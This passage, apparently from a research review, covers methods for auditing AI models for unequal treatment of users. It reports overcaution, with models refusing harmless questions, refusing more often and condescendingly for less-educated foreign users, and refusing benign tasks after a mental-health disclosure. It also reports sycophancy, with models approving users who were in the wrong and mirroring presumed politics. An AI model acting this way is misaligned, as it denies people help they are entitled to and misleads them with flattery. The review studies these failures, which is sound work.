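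The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the *m* results from the smallest *p*-value to the largest, finds the last one whose *p*-value is at most 0.05 × rank ÷ *m*, and flags that result and all those ranked before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups, rather than the chance of any false alarm at all. It suits an exploratory search, but a confirmatory test that could delay a release needs the stricter rule.

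Correcting for multiple tests makes a finding of no disparity even less informative. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that an audit produces the same null result whether there is no disparity, the disparity is somewhere the audit didn't test, or the subgroup was too small to reveal it.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a score with the same ambiguity. The score counts only the part of a subgroup's gap that chance can't explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. A 9-point gap with an interval from 2 to 16 scores 2, and one with an interval from −3 to 21 scores 0. This keeps developers from reacting to noise, but a tiny subgroup that gets terrible service will usually score 0 too. An evaluator should mark tiny subgroups that score 0 as "unresolved" and report the smallest gap the test could have detected.

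### Why synthetic users do not remove the limit

An evaluator who invents the users still faces these limits, even though a script can send a million requests on behalf of elderly Hispanic women. The formulas above assume independent observations, and a million answers to one invented woman are not independent. They can show very precisely how the assistant treats her, but not whether it reacts to her age and ethnicity or to something else in her biography, such as her job or the way she writes.

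Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a test of five commercial speech recognisers that used 4,282 audio snippets from 105 speakers. When they treated each snippet as independent, they found a significant interaction between race and gender (*p* < 0.001). When they first averaged each speaker's snippets, reducing the sample size to 105, the separate effects of race and gender remained, but the data no longer supported an interaction. They concluded that the evidence supported only additive harms, but noted that an interaction might still exist.

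A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent observations that a set of repeated ones is worth. For *k* biographies with *m* answers each:

effective sample size = *k* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike the answers to one biography are. It is 0 if knowing the biography tells you nothing more about the answer, and 1 if every answer to it is the same. With ρ at 0.1, the results for one subgroup would be:

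| Biographies | Answers to each | Total answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 96 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,818 |

Using ten times as many biographies, with the same total number of answers, multiplies the effective sample size by seven, whereas collecting fifty times as many answers to the original ten biographies barely increases it. An evaluator can't estimate ρ with only one biography per subgroup, and the accent study had the same problem because it used one voice per subgroup.

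The same reasoning applies to first names and to the template, the fixed text into which a researcher inserts an identity. Rahul and colleagues spread their 10,000 personas over 50 everyday scenes, such as a queue at a public office, so that the results would not depend on any single scene's wording. They assigned the scenes at random to keep a peculiar scene from favouring one subgroup. They also set the models to give their most likely answer every time. A repeated prompt should then return the same answer, so only varying the personas can add information.

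The number of questions also limits what an evaluation can show. If every subgroup sends the same 40 questions, the evaluator can compare the answers question by question, which makes the comparison more precise by removing the variation between easy and hard questions. The conclusion still rests on 40 questions. Sending each one five times reduces the effect of randomness in the assistant's replies but doesn't show how the assistant would handle a different question.

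Having a model write thousands of new biographies helps only if they differ in the ways that real people do. The best case for generated data comes from van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* They trained a generator on a real test set of tabular records and used it to produce more records for small subgroups. This gave more accurate estimates for those subgroups than the real records alone. They acknowledge that the generated records add no new information. The generator applies patterns from the whole dataset to the small subgroup, so using it is another way of borrowing and could likewise smooth away whatever makes the subgroup unusual.

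Before a large test, an evaluator can estimate ρ by running a pilot with perhaps 20 biographies per subgroup and a few answers to each. If ρ is close to zero, collecting more answers is the cheapest way to gain precision. If it is 0.1 or higher, the money is better spent on paying people from the subgroup to write new messages.

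## Refusals and withheld answers

Researchers define refusals in different ways, and the definition can change which group appears to fare worst.

### Counting refusals

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", but this misses polite evasions. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, give the example of a user who asks how people cheat on tests and is advised to study instead. They therefore also had GPT-4o label every answer. ChatGPT tended to change the subject instead of apologising when the supposed user was a teenager, so the phrase search found fewer refusals for teenagers than for older users. But GPT-4o's labels showed that ChatGPT refused the oldest group least on requests for restricted information.

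A phrase search can also flag real answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a manual check of 67 flagged answers, four of which did respond to the question and merely contained the phrase in the middle. The same paper warns about bias tests that discard refusals before scoring. A model could refuse questions about one nationality far more often than questions about another and still get a perfect score on such a test.

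Human readers can settle doubtful cases, but they also need a definition of refusal. *Dialect vs Demographics* counts evasions such as "provide the full prompt" as refusals, and a hand check of 504 answers showed that its phrase list caught nearly all refusals. All 1,743 refusals it recorded came from the small open model Gemma 3 12B, and only 38 were outright. Users who said they were White got the most outright refusals (15), while users who said they were Black got the most evasions (630), so which group looks worse off depends on the definition. The test asked the model to complete fragments of Wikipedia sentences, so some of the evasions may reflect confusion about the request.

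### Justified and false refusals

A refusal rate means little unless the evaluator knows how many of the requests deserved an answer. If one group's test messages include more questions about explosives, a higher refusal rate for that group may be correct. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) similarly argues that when some groups in a test set appear in more toxic texts than others, unadjusted comparisons misrepresent which groups a model protects too much or too little. The paper also found that a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests barely predicts how readily it complies with harmful ones, so evaluators have to measure both, preferably with harmless and harmful versions of the same task.

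Some recent models still refuse many harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models benign biology questions about established proteins and published laboratory methods. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, while twelve other models refused fewer than 7%. The benchmark doesn't compare users, but when a model refuses this often, its refusal rate could differ substantially between users.

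### The study of education, English and country

Poole-Dayan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a user's identity can cause false refusals, because every question in their test had a harmless, known answer. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from 2024 or earlier, although the paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026.

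Each prompt consisted of a biography followed by a multiple-choice question. Some biographies described Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston; Dr. Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is "not so perfect"; Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'"; and Alexei, from a Russian village, who likes fishing and old cars. The paper admits that the biographies are caricatures. Others were used to compare men and women from the United States, Iran and China.

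Refusals rose sharply in only one model, for one combination of user groups. The last column below is the refusal rate expected for foreign users with less schooling if the effects of the two traits simply add together, calculated from the other three groups.

| Questions refused | No biography | US, more schooling | US, less schooling | Foreign, more schooling | Foreign, less schooling | Additive prediction |
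|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | 3.32% | 3.01% | 3.77% | 10.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.16% | 1.55% | 0.60% | 1.83% | 1.0% |

Claude's 10.9% refusal rate is about three times the additive prediction. Multiplying the ratios predicts 3.4%, so the observed rate is well above the prediction on either scale. Less schooling slightly lowered the refusal rate for Americans, and being foreign raised it by less than half a percentage point for educated users. A single-axis analysis would have reported a gap of about 3 points for schooling and 4 for origin, but both gaps come almost entirely from refusals to less educated foreign users.

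The paper reports that when Claude refused less educated users, its language was condescending, patronising or mocking 43.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. These are percentages of refusals, not of all answers, according to MIT News' *Study*. Claude also withheld answers on certain subjects from less educated Iranian and Russian users, including nuclear power, anatomy, women's health and the September 11 attacks. It told one of these users that a question about ovulation was unrelated to his interest in fishing and cars, although it answered the question correctly for everyone else.

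### Accuracy and the additive prediction

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no user biography. On the science questions, the drop for less educated users was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama 3 and not significant for GPT-4. Less educated non-native speakers fared worst.

One of the paper's experiments allows a fairly clean check for an interaction because it used four biographies that differed in education and country but had the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. The final column is again calculated from the first three.

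| Correct answers | US, more schooling | Iran, more schooling | US, less schooling | Iran, less schooling | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, TruthfulQA | 76.5% | 77.4% | 74.1% | 66.2% | 74.9% |
| Claude, SciQ | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 79.9% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 48.5% | 48.4% | 45.7% | 50.1% | 45.5% |
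| Llama 3, SciQ | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% | 83.8% |

If each question counts as one independent observation, chance could make the combined effect differ from the sum of the separate effects by roughly 3 to 7 points, depending on the row. Claude's shortfalls of 9 and 23 points are larger than that, so its combined effect exceeds the sum. GPT-4 shows no sign of an interaction.

Llama 3 fell 18 points short of the prediction on the science questions, but the pattern was different. It scored almost as low for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, and its scores with all four biographies were far below the 88.7% it achieved without one, so it would be misleading to describe the drop as specific to the Iranian.

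The comparison of three countries shows the same pattern. On the science questions, Claude was less accurate for less educated users than for educated ones, by about 3 points for Americans and about 12 for Iranians and Chinese. For GPT-4 the gap was 2 to 3 points in every country, so its bias against less educated users depended little or not at all on country. These education gaps are less well controlled, because the researchers adapted the educated biographies from real ones and generated the others. Claude was also 1 to 2 points less accurate for women than for men in most of these comparisons, although only the name changed.

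Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal lowers it as much as a mistake does. Some of Claude's 23-point shortfall must therefore come from withheld answers. The conclusion also rests on a handful of biographies, so it may not hold for other people like those described.

In some cases, Claude also seems to have role-played the user, Jimmy or Alexei, instead of answering him. The prompt put the biography directly before the question, with nothing to show where the user's introduction ended. Several of the published replies speak *as* the user: one mentions "my schoolin'", and another says that people in "my village" don't worry about investing. Some of the refusals may therefore belong with the role-play studies, although others, such as the reply about ovulation, plainly address the user.

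### ChatGPT and the football fans

Li and colleagues sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They had it write five introductions for each kind of user, and kept only requests it had refused for some users but not all. Some asked for information that OpenAI's rules restricted, and others asked it to argue a left-wing or right-wing position. Many of these refusals may have been justified, so the study measures uneven treatment rather than false refusals.

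ChatGPT refused requests for restricted information more often from women than from men, and more often from Asian Americans than from Black, White or Hispanic users. It refused political requests mainly from people whose stated politics clashed with the request, which is closer to sycophancy than to caution. It refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more than fans of any other team in all three categories, and it treated fans of teams with conservative supporters more like declared conservatives (a correlation of 0.42).

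To check their method, the researchers compared two sets of introductions for Black users and two for White users. Refusal rates differed significantly between sets representing the same identity for requests for restricted information, but not for political requests. The gaps by age, gender and race on restricted information are each based on one set of five people, so they could partly reflect those particular introductions. The study varied one attribute at a time, so it did not test combinations.

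### Newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated Poole-Dayan and co-authors' experiment on current models. The nearest study, *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), put biographies before questions from national election surveys. It crossed political ideology, race, gender, age and education to make 2,700 user profiles. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the prompts and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%.

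Haiku's refusal rate varied most with the user's ideology. It refused 25.5% of prompts from conservatives, 16.2% from liberals and 11.9% from users described as neutral. Among racial groups, it refused White users most. No attribute, including education, changed GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate by more than 5 percentage points, but its average rate was only 2.4%, so a smaller gap could still be large relative to that average. The group refused most can also differ between models from the same company. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most (43%), while Llama 4 Scout refused White users most (11.9%).

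These results only partly answer whether the old pattern persists. Declining to take a side on abortion, the subject Haiku refused most, is defensible only if the policy is applied evenly. The biographies didn't vary English proficiency, and the paper reports refusals by only one user attribute at a time, so it can't show whether any combination of attributes raises refusals by more than the sum of their separate effects. The paper's definition of refusal also matters. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts even after retries, mostly because it wrote overviews of the issue without choosing an answer.

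Harmless tasks give better evidence of false refusals. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested tool-using models on harmless and harmful versions of 176 multi-step tasks. In one condition, the user gave a short, ordinary biography (a project coordinator who likes films). In another, the user added the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

| Harmless tasks refused | No biography | Ordinary biography | Mental health sentence added |
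|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |

Opus refused 14 more of the 176 tasks when the extra sentence was added. Disclosure generally had modest effects, and not all of them remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But refusals rose in all three models, on tasks the assistant should have done. An ordinary biography alone accounted for more than half of the total rise in Haiku and Opus.

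Other recent tests suggest that outright refusal has become a poor measure of unequal service in some settings. *HealMed* (2026) asked four commercial models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and counted only explicit refusals that gave no substantive information. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall and 2% in Zulu, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The language of a question only roughly indicates who is asking. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) varied the fluency of English writing requests and found substantially worse answers to the least fluent ones across 34 open models. Non-native speakers may now be more likely to get a poor answer than a refusal.

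### How much the persona matters

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas on 16 open models, with three tasks and nine prompt wordings, to measure how much of the variation in refusals comes from the persona. Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so the study gave each text ten random pairings of persona and wording.

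The personas are third parties, not users or roles for the model to play. In a typical prompt, the model has to predict whether "a Black person" would classify a text as offensive. The study therefore belongs with research on how models treat people described to them, and its figures do not show how often an assistant refuses Black users.

The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. The overall refusal rate was about 7%. Estimated roughly from the published averages, the rates for individual models differed from this by 9 percentage points on average, those for tasks by 5, and those for personas by about 2. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the prompts about offensive texts, while Qwen2.5 32B refused none. Overall, the models refused 1.4% of prompts about logic and 14.7% of those about offensiveness.

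Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated persona effects. That is fair as an average over 16 models, but several of them hardly ever refused anybody, so the average is less reassuring for people who use the others. Across all models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. For most of the older Llama models, the rate for the Black persona was close to half.

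The study may have overcounted refusals, because it treated any answer that began with "No," as a refusal and did not check the labels by hand. "No, a Muslim person would not call this offensive" is a valid answer to some of its prompts. In Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B, nearly all the recorded refusals on offensive texts came from the prompts that allowed a free reply, where such answers are most likely. The persona effect in those two models may therefore be partly measurement error.

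Studies that tell a model to play a person are even less direct evidence of how models treat users, and their results conflict. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B was asked to answer a survey about abortion as 627 different people. It refused most often when the person was young, less educated, more religious or non-White, and no other model in the study refused at all. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), giving the model either of two roles sharply reduced refusals in a psychology experiment. Plaza-del-Arco and co-authors report that *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* found arbitrary differences in refusals even between similar roles. At most, these results suggest combinations to test on users, such as young religious people with little schooling.

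### Possible causes

Poole-Dayan and co-authors suggest that training on human ratings causes these gaps. People who know little about a subject may rate answers highly when they confirm what those people already believe, so a model could learn to give less educated users less accurate answers. This would explain mistakes better than refusals, for which they propose that training discourages a model from answering people it might mislead. Nobody has tested either idea on these gaps. Doing so would require comparing the same model before and after this training. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that related models refuse in similar ways, which points to the later stages of training, but that finding concerns how much a model refuses overall, not which users it refuses.

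Claude may instead have inferred that some users would not understand the answer, though this too is untested. It is consistent with Claude's remark that a science question was outside a villager's life experience, and with how little educated foreigners lost. But a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, and the replies in which Claude played the user suggest another explanation.

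Yildirim's experiment partly tests whether models refuse more requests out of caution towards people who seem vulnerable. Adding a sentence about mental health to the biography made models refuse harmless tasks more often than they did with the biography alone. In a smaller test, sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect, so a general caution towards people with health problems does not fully explain the refusals. Yildirim notes that the mental health sentence might also trigger a safety filter that looks for certain words, or distract the model from the task.

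There is some evidence that models refuse in reaction to identity words. In Plaza-del-Arco and co-authors' results, a White person had the second-highest refusal rate after a Black person, which looks more like sensitivity to any mention of race than hostility to one group. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Gemma 3 evaded about 630 of 2,200 requests when the user stated that he was Black, 116 when the instruction used African American English, and 95 in the control, which used standard English with no biography. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes the lower rate for dialect as dialect getting past the safety training, but the control suggests a simpler explanation, that stating the identity raised the rate. The other model in that study, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused, so this explanation can't be general either.

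An evaluator could separate some of these causes by giving Alexei the same biography, marking clearly where it ends, and having him ask about river fish and carburettors as well as astronomy. If the model refuses only the astronomy questions, the refusals probably reflect an assumption about what he can understand. If it refuses the carburettor questions just as often, the cause is more likely to be something in the biography. Changing the biography one sentence at a time would then show which part triggers the refusals.

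## Sycophancy towards different users

An assistant that refuses nobody can still tell some users what they would like to hear. Three behaviours that researchers study under the name of sycophancy could depend on who is asking. The assistant may approve of something the user did, lean towards opinions associated with the user's group, or give weaker answers to users who seem less educated. Each needs its own score and baseline:

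| Behaviour | What the user sends | What the evaluator counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving of the user's actions | An account of a conflict in which most people would blame the user | Answers that find no fault with the user | Human verdicts, and answers to the same account with no identity |
| Mirroring presumed opinions | A political question, with no opinion stated | How far the answer moves towards the group's typical view | The answer with no identity |
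| Giving weaker answers | A factual question, with no belief stated | Mistakes and missing information | The error rate with no identity |

Combining different forms of sycophancy in one score would be misleading. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks, one that ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model and one that ranks it as the least. The first tests whether a model gives in to factual objections, and the second tests for flattering or indirect advice. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) also found that the effect of information about the user depends on the form of sycophancy.

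Giving some users weaker answers doesn't fit the definition of sycophancy well, because a user who states no belief gives the model nothing to agree with. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual errors, and only one covered subtler adjustments to a user's supposed ability, such as lowering standards. As early as 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model answered less accurately when users introduced themselves as uneducated. Poole-Dayan and co-authors later found the largest drops in accuracy for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

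### How readily models approve

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*) and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One of the three datasets contained 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of these cases on average. For statements describing deception, illegal conduct and other harmful acts, the rate was 47%.

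The 47% leaves out answers that neither approved nor disapproved, and a typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements. Leaving out neutral answers could distort a comparison between groups. Suppose an assistant approves of 20 out of 100 actions by women and 20 out of 100 by men, but disapproves of 10 of the women's and 20 of the men's. Its approval rate among clear verdicts is 67% for women and 50% for men, even though it approved equally often. Evaluators should publish the number of approving, disapproving and neutral answers, especially since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral answer as approval.

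Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how a model's approval affects users. (The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two, with 1,604 people.) In the most realistic of the three, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who got approval felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

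The researchers looked for differences between participants. The effects persisted after they controlled for demographics, and no trait significantly changed how much approval raised people's trust or wish to return. They conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. But these results are weak evidence that approval affects all groups equally. In the live experiment, approval lowered willingness to repair by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The margin for a difference between women and men would be about twice as large, so the experiment could have missed a gap as big as the effect itself.

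Nor can these experiments show whether models approve of some groups more often, because the researchers decided at random who would get approval.

### Two weeks of students' conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing that question. In the study, 38 students from 11 US colleges used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking whatever they would normally ask. Each student sent 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models before asking them new questions.

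To measure approval, they adapted 10 conflicts from Reddit posts. The forum had blamed the writer of each post. Each adapted conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models answered with four kinds of context: none, unrelated artificial conversations, the student's own conversation, and a "memory profile" (a short summary of the student's personality drawn from that conversation). GPT-4o counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of the answers they checked.

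A regression then estimated how context changed the rate of approval:

approval = conflict + context × (β₁ + β₂ × understanding + β₃ × man + β₄ × liberal + β₅ × man × liberal)

"Conflict" gives each of the 10 stories its own starting level. "Man" and "liberal" are 1 if they describe the student and 0 otherwise. "Understanding", available for two of the models, is the student's rating of how accurately the model guessed their personality. β₅ measures the interaction between gender and politics.

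The table gives the approval rate without context, then the percentage-point change (β₁) for each kind of context. Asterisks mark changes that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The last column gives β₅ for memory profiles, with a 95% margin of error calculated from the published standard errors.

| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversation | Memory profile | Gender × politics |
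|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 | +2.1 | +32.7* | +2.6 ± 16 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3* | +4.5* | +16.4* | +3.6 ± 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8* | +4.9 | +2.8 | −5.0 ± 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2* | +11.7* | +45.0* | +13.2 ± 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2* | +24.7* | −6.3 | +5.5 ± 11 |

The memory profile came with an instruction to respond to the user's personality, so the instruction may have caused part of the rise. Unrelated conversations also increased approval in three models, and personal information cannot explain that increase.

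The figures for students' conversations and memory profiles need careful reading. Because of the way the regression is built, β₁ is the change for students who were neither men nor liberal, and there were only eight of them. Adding the other coefficients gives the change for each group. For Gemini with a memory profile, the results are:

| Rise in approval, in points | Not liberal | Liberal |
|---|---|---|
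| Women and non-binary students | 45.0 (8 students) | 42.1 (11 students) |
| Men | 37.4 (13 students) | 47.7 (6 students) |

The additive prediction for liberal men is 45.0 − 7.6 − 2.9 = 34.5 points, and their actual figure is 13.2 points higher. This is the largest interaction in the table, and it depends on six people. The data are compatible with anything from no interaction to one of about 27 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it reached about 24 points.

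Jain and colleagues found no significant effect of gender, politics or their combination, and suggest that the presence and type of context matter more than who the user is. This is convincing for Gemini's memory profiles, which raised approval by at least 37 points in every group. But a sample of 38 students is too small to rule out substantial differences between groups. An earlier study by Cheng and co-authors found less approval when the person asking for advice was male. In the newer study, the descriptions of the conflicts did not mention the user's gender, although most of the conversations and profiles revealed it.

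To measure the mirroring of opinions, students rated policy proposals from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini on topics such as abortion and taxes. Each model wrote one version with the student's conversation and one without it, and the student rated from 1 to 4 how closely each version matched their own politics. The conversation alone made no significant difference, but the match improved when the model had guessed the student's politics accurately. For each extra point of accuracy on a five-point scale, the match improved by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

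A group could therefore get more mirroring just because its members reveal more about their politics. Jain and colleagues had too few participants to test this. They also report that students rated the two versions differently 48% of the time. Some of those differences could come from ordinary variation between answers, since nobody rated two versions that were both written without context.

### Opinions presumed from identity

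Models can also mirror an opinion the user never stated. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models short news items about policy. They varied whether the prompt described the user as one of nine political types, such as "Committed Conservatives", and whether the user argued for a left-wing or right-wing view. Three models, two of which were among the 13, rated each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

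The description alone moved all 13 models towards the views expected of that type of user. Models that reacted strongly to the description tended to react weakly to a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5 was an extreme case: right-wing and left-wing descriptions pulled its answers 15.8 points apart, but it leaned away from opinions that users stated. A benchmark that used only stated opinions would have rated it as resistant to sycophancy.

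Fu and colleagues report that identity and opinion together shifted the answers less than the sum of their separate shifts. Part of that gap may come from adding distances, as with the film recommendations discussed earlier. The experiment also crosses identity with opinion, so it does not test how two identity attributes combine.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did cross several attributes, in the 2,700 biographies described in the previous section. Answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. After allowing for the other attributes, ideology accounted for 18% and 10% of the variation in those two models' answers, while race, gender, age and education each accounted for less than 1%.

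However, their regression estimates a separate effect for each attribute and has no interaction terms. Other recent work varies one attribute at a time. For instance, *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts cases in which a model agrees with a user in one language but in none of the others.

There is therefore very little evidence on combinations of attributes in current models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues have suitable data on political opinions but don't include an interaction term in their analysis. Jain and colleagues estimated an interaction, but their data included six liberal men, and newer versions have since replaced the models they tested. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results on weaker answers for combinations of attributes are older still. The quickest improvement would be to add interaction terms to the analysis of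 the 2,700 biographies, which anyone could do once the researchers release the data as planned.

### Confidence mistaken for identity

People from different groups may also argue differently, and a model may react to those differences. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models accept a false claim more often when its source seems more credible. A user who cites "the latest research" may therefore get more agreement than one who cites a friend. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that users' characteristics affect sycophancy by shaping the cues users give in conversation.

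Suppose an assistant accepts 30% of false claims that users state confidently and 10% of those they state tentatively, whoever the user is. If 80% of one group's messages are confident and only 20% of another's are, the assistant accepts 26% of the first group's false claims and 14% of the second's. The first group gets worse information, but hiding users' names and biographies from the model would not help, because the model is reacting to how confidently they state their claims.

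Vocabulary can have the same effect. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues replaced politically loaded terms in multiple-choice questions with the other side's equivalents, GPT-6 Luna's answers moved by 1.01 points, more than the 0.68-point difference between its answers to declared liberals and conservatives.

A user's stated identity can also be evidence about whether their claim is true. If a nurse and a plumber make the same claim about a drug, it is reasonable to give the nurse's view more weight when the answer is uncertain. A test of bias should therefore use claims that are clearly false, so that no user's credentials could justify agreement.

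### A crossed test of false claims

An evaluator could separate these explanations with the following test, using language and schooling as the two attributes.

1. **Choose 100 factual questions and a common false belief about each.** One might be whether leftover antibiotics cure flu.

2. **Write the senders.** For each question, the evaluator writes four biographies that differ only in language background and schooling. A fifth sender gives no personal information, and a sixth mentions only something neutral, such as a hobby. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which varied users' nationality, included a neutral persona of this kind.

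3. **Vary the belief.** Each sender asks the question without stating a belief, then with the false belief, then with the correct one, each time in a new chat. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) uses correct beliefs as a reference in this way. Without them, a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score.

4. **Vary the wording.** Every sender states each belief tentatively, plainly, confidently and with an appeal to authority, in the same words as the other senders. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) has templates for several such styles, from "Could there be some doubt here?" to "It's definitely". *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also varies how reliable the speaker claims to be, which evaluators should keep separate from forcefulness.

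5. **Score the answers blind.** An assistant might write "since you are still learning English", so someone first removes every remark that reveals the sender. The scorers then see the answers in random order and mark whether each one accepts the false belief, corrects it or does neither.

Every sender needs nine messages per question: one that states no belief, four that state the false belief in different wordings, and four that do the same for the correct belief. Each model therefore gives 100 × 6 × 9 = 5,400 answers.

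The questions without a belief separate sycophancy from weaker answers. Here are invented results for two of the four identities:

| Wrong answers | Native speaker, more schooling | Non-native speaker, less schooling |
|---|---|---|
| No belief stated | 4% | 12% |
| False belief stated | 12% | 20% |
| Increase | 8 points | 8 points |

The false belief sways the model equally in both cases, so the 8-point gap comes entirely from weaker answers to one user. A test that included only false beliefs would find this gap, and evaluators might mistake it for sycophancy. If the increase were 8 points for one user and 15 for the other, the model would be deferring more to the second.

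To find an interaction, the evaluator compares the increases for all four identities within each wording. An interaction that appears in all four wordings is good evidence that the combination of identities matters. If it appears only when users sound confident, the model may be reacting differently to confidence from different people. If mentioning a hobby changes the answers as much as the biographies do, the model is probably reacting to personal details in general.

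This test leaves out differences in how people argue, because every sender uses the same words. The evaluator should also pay people from each of the four groups to state the same false beliefs in their own words. If those messages produce a larger gap than the scripted ones, writing style probably accounts for some of the difference. In that case, the developer should work on how the model responds to confident or tentative claims from anyone.

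## Quality of advice on health, law and pay

An assistant can give some users worse advice even if it never refuses or flatters anyone. This is harder to measure than refusal because a different answer may be a better one. Suppose a man and a woman, both aged 30, ask about sudden lower abdominal pain. The assistant should warn the woman about ectopic pregnancy, so giving both users the same answer would serve her worse. But if it tells only the man to go to hospital that day, she gets worse advice for no medical reason. A test that measures only how much the answers differ can't show whether the difference is medically justified.

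### Tailored advice or worse advice

One solution is to decide before the test whether identity should matter. Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) did this with clinicians who specialise in LGBTQIA+ health in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*. A gay man with a cough and a runny nose needs the same list of possible causes as any other man. But a man who has sex with men may need particular tests for sexually transmitted infections, so a different answer about testing is correct. Other questions are less clear. For example, the accuracy of a standard kidney function estimate for a trans man might depend on whether he takes testosterone.

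Even when identity shouldn't matter, a difference between answers doesn't show which group is worse off. If an assistant tells 60% of Black users and 50% of White users with the same symptom to see a doctor, it may be overcautious with one group or careless with the other. Researchers can settle this with an expert standard, in which doctors who don't know who the user is decide beforehand whether the symptom needs a visit, and scorers then mark each answer right or wrong. Outcomes, such as whether a diagnosis proved correct or what salary a user got, would be better evidence, but none of the studies below followed people after they got advice.

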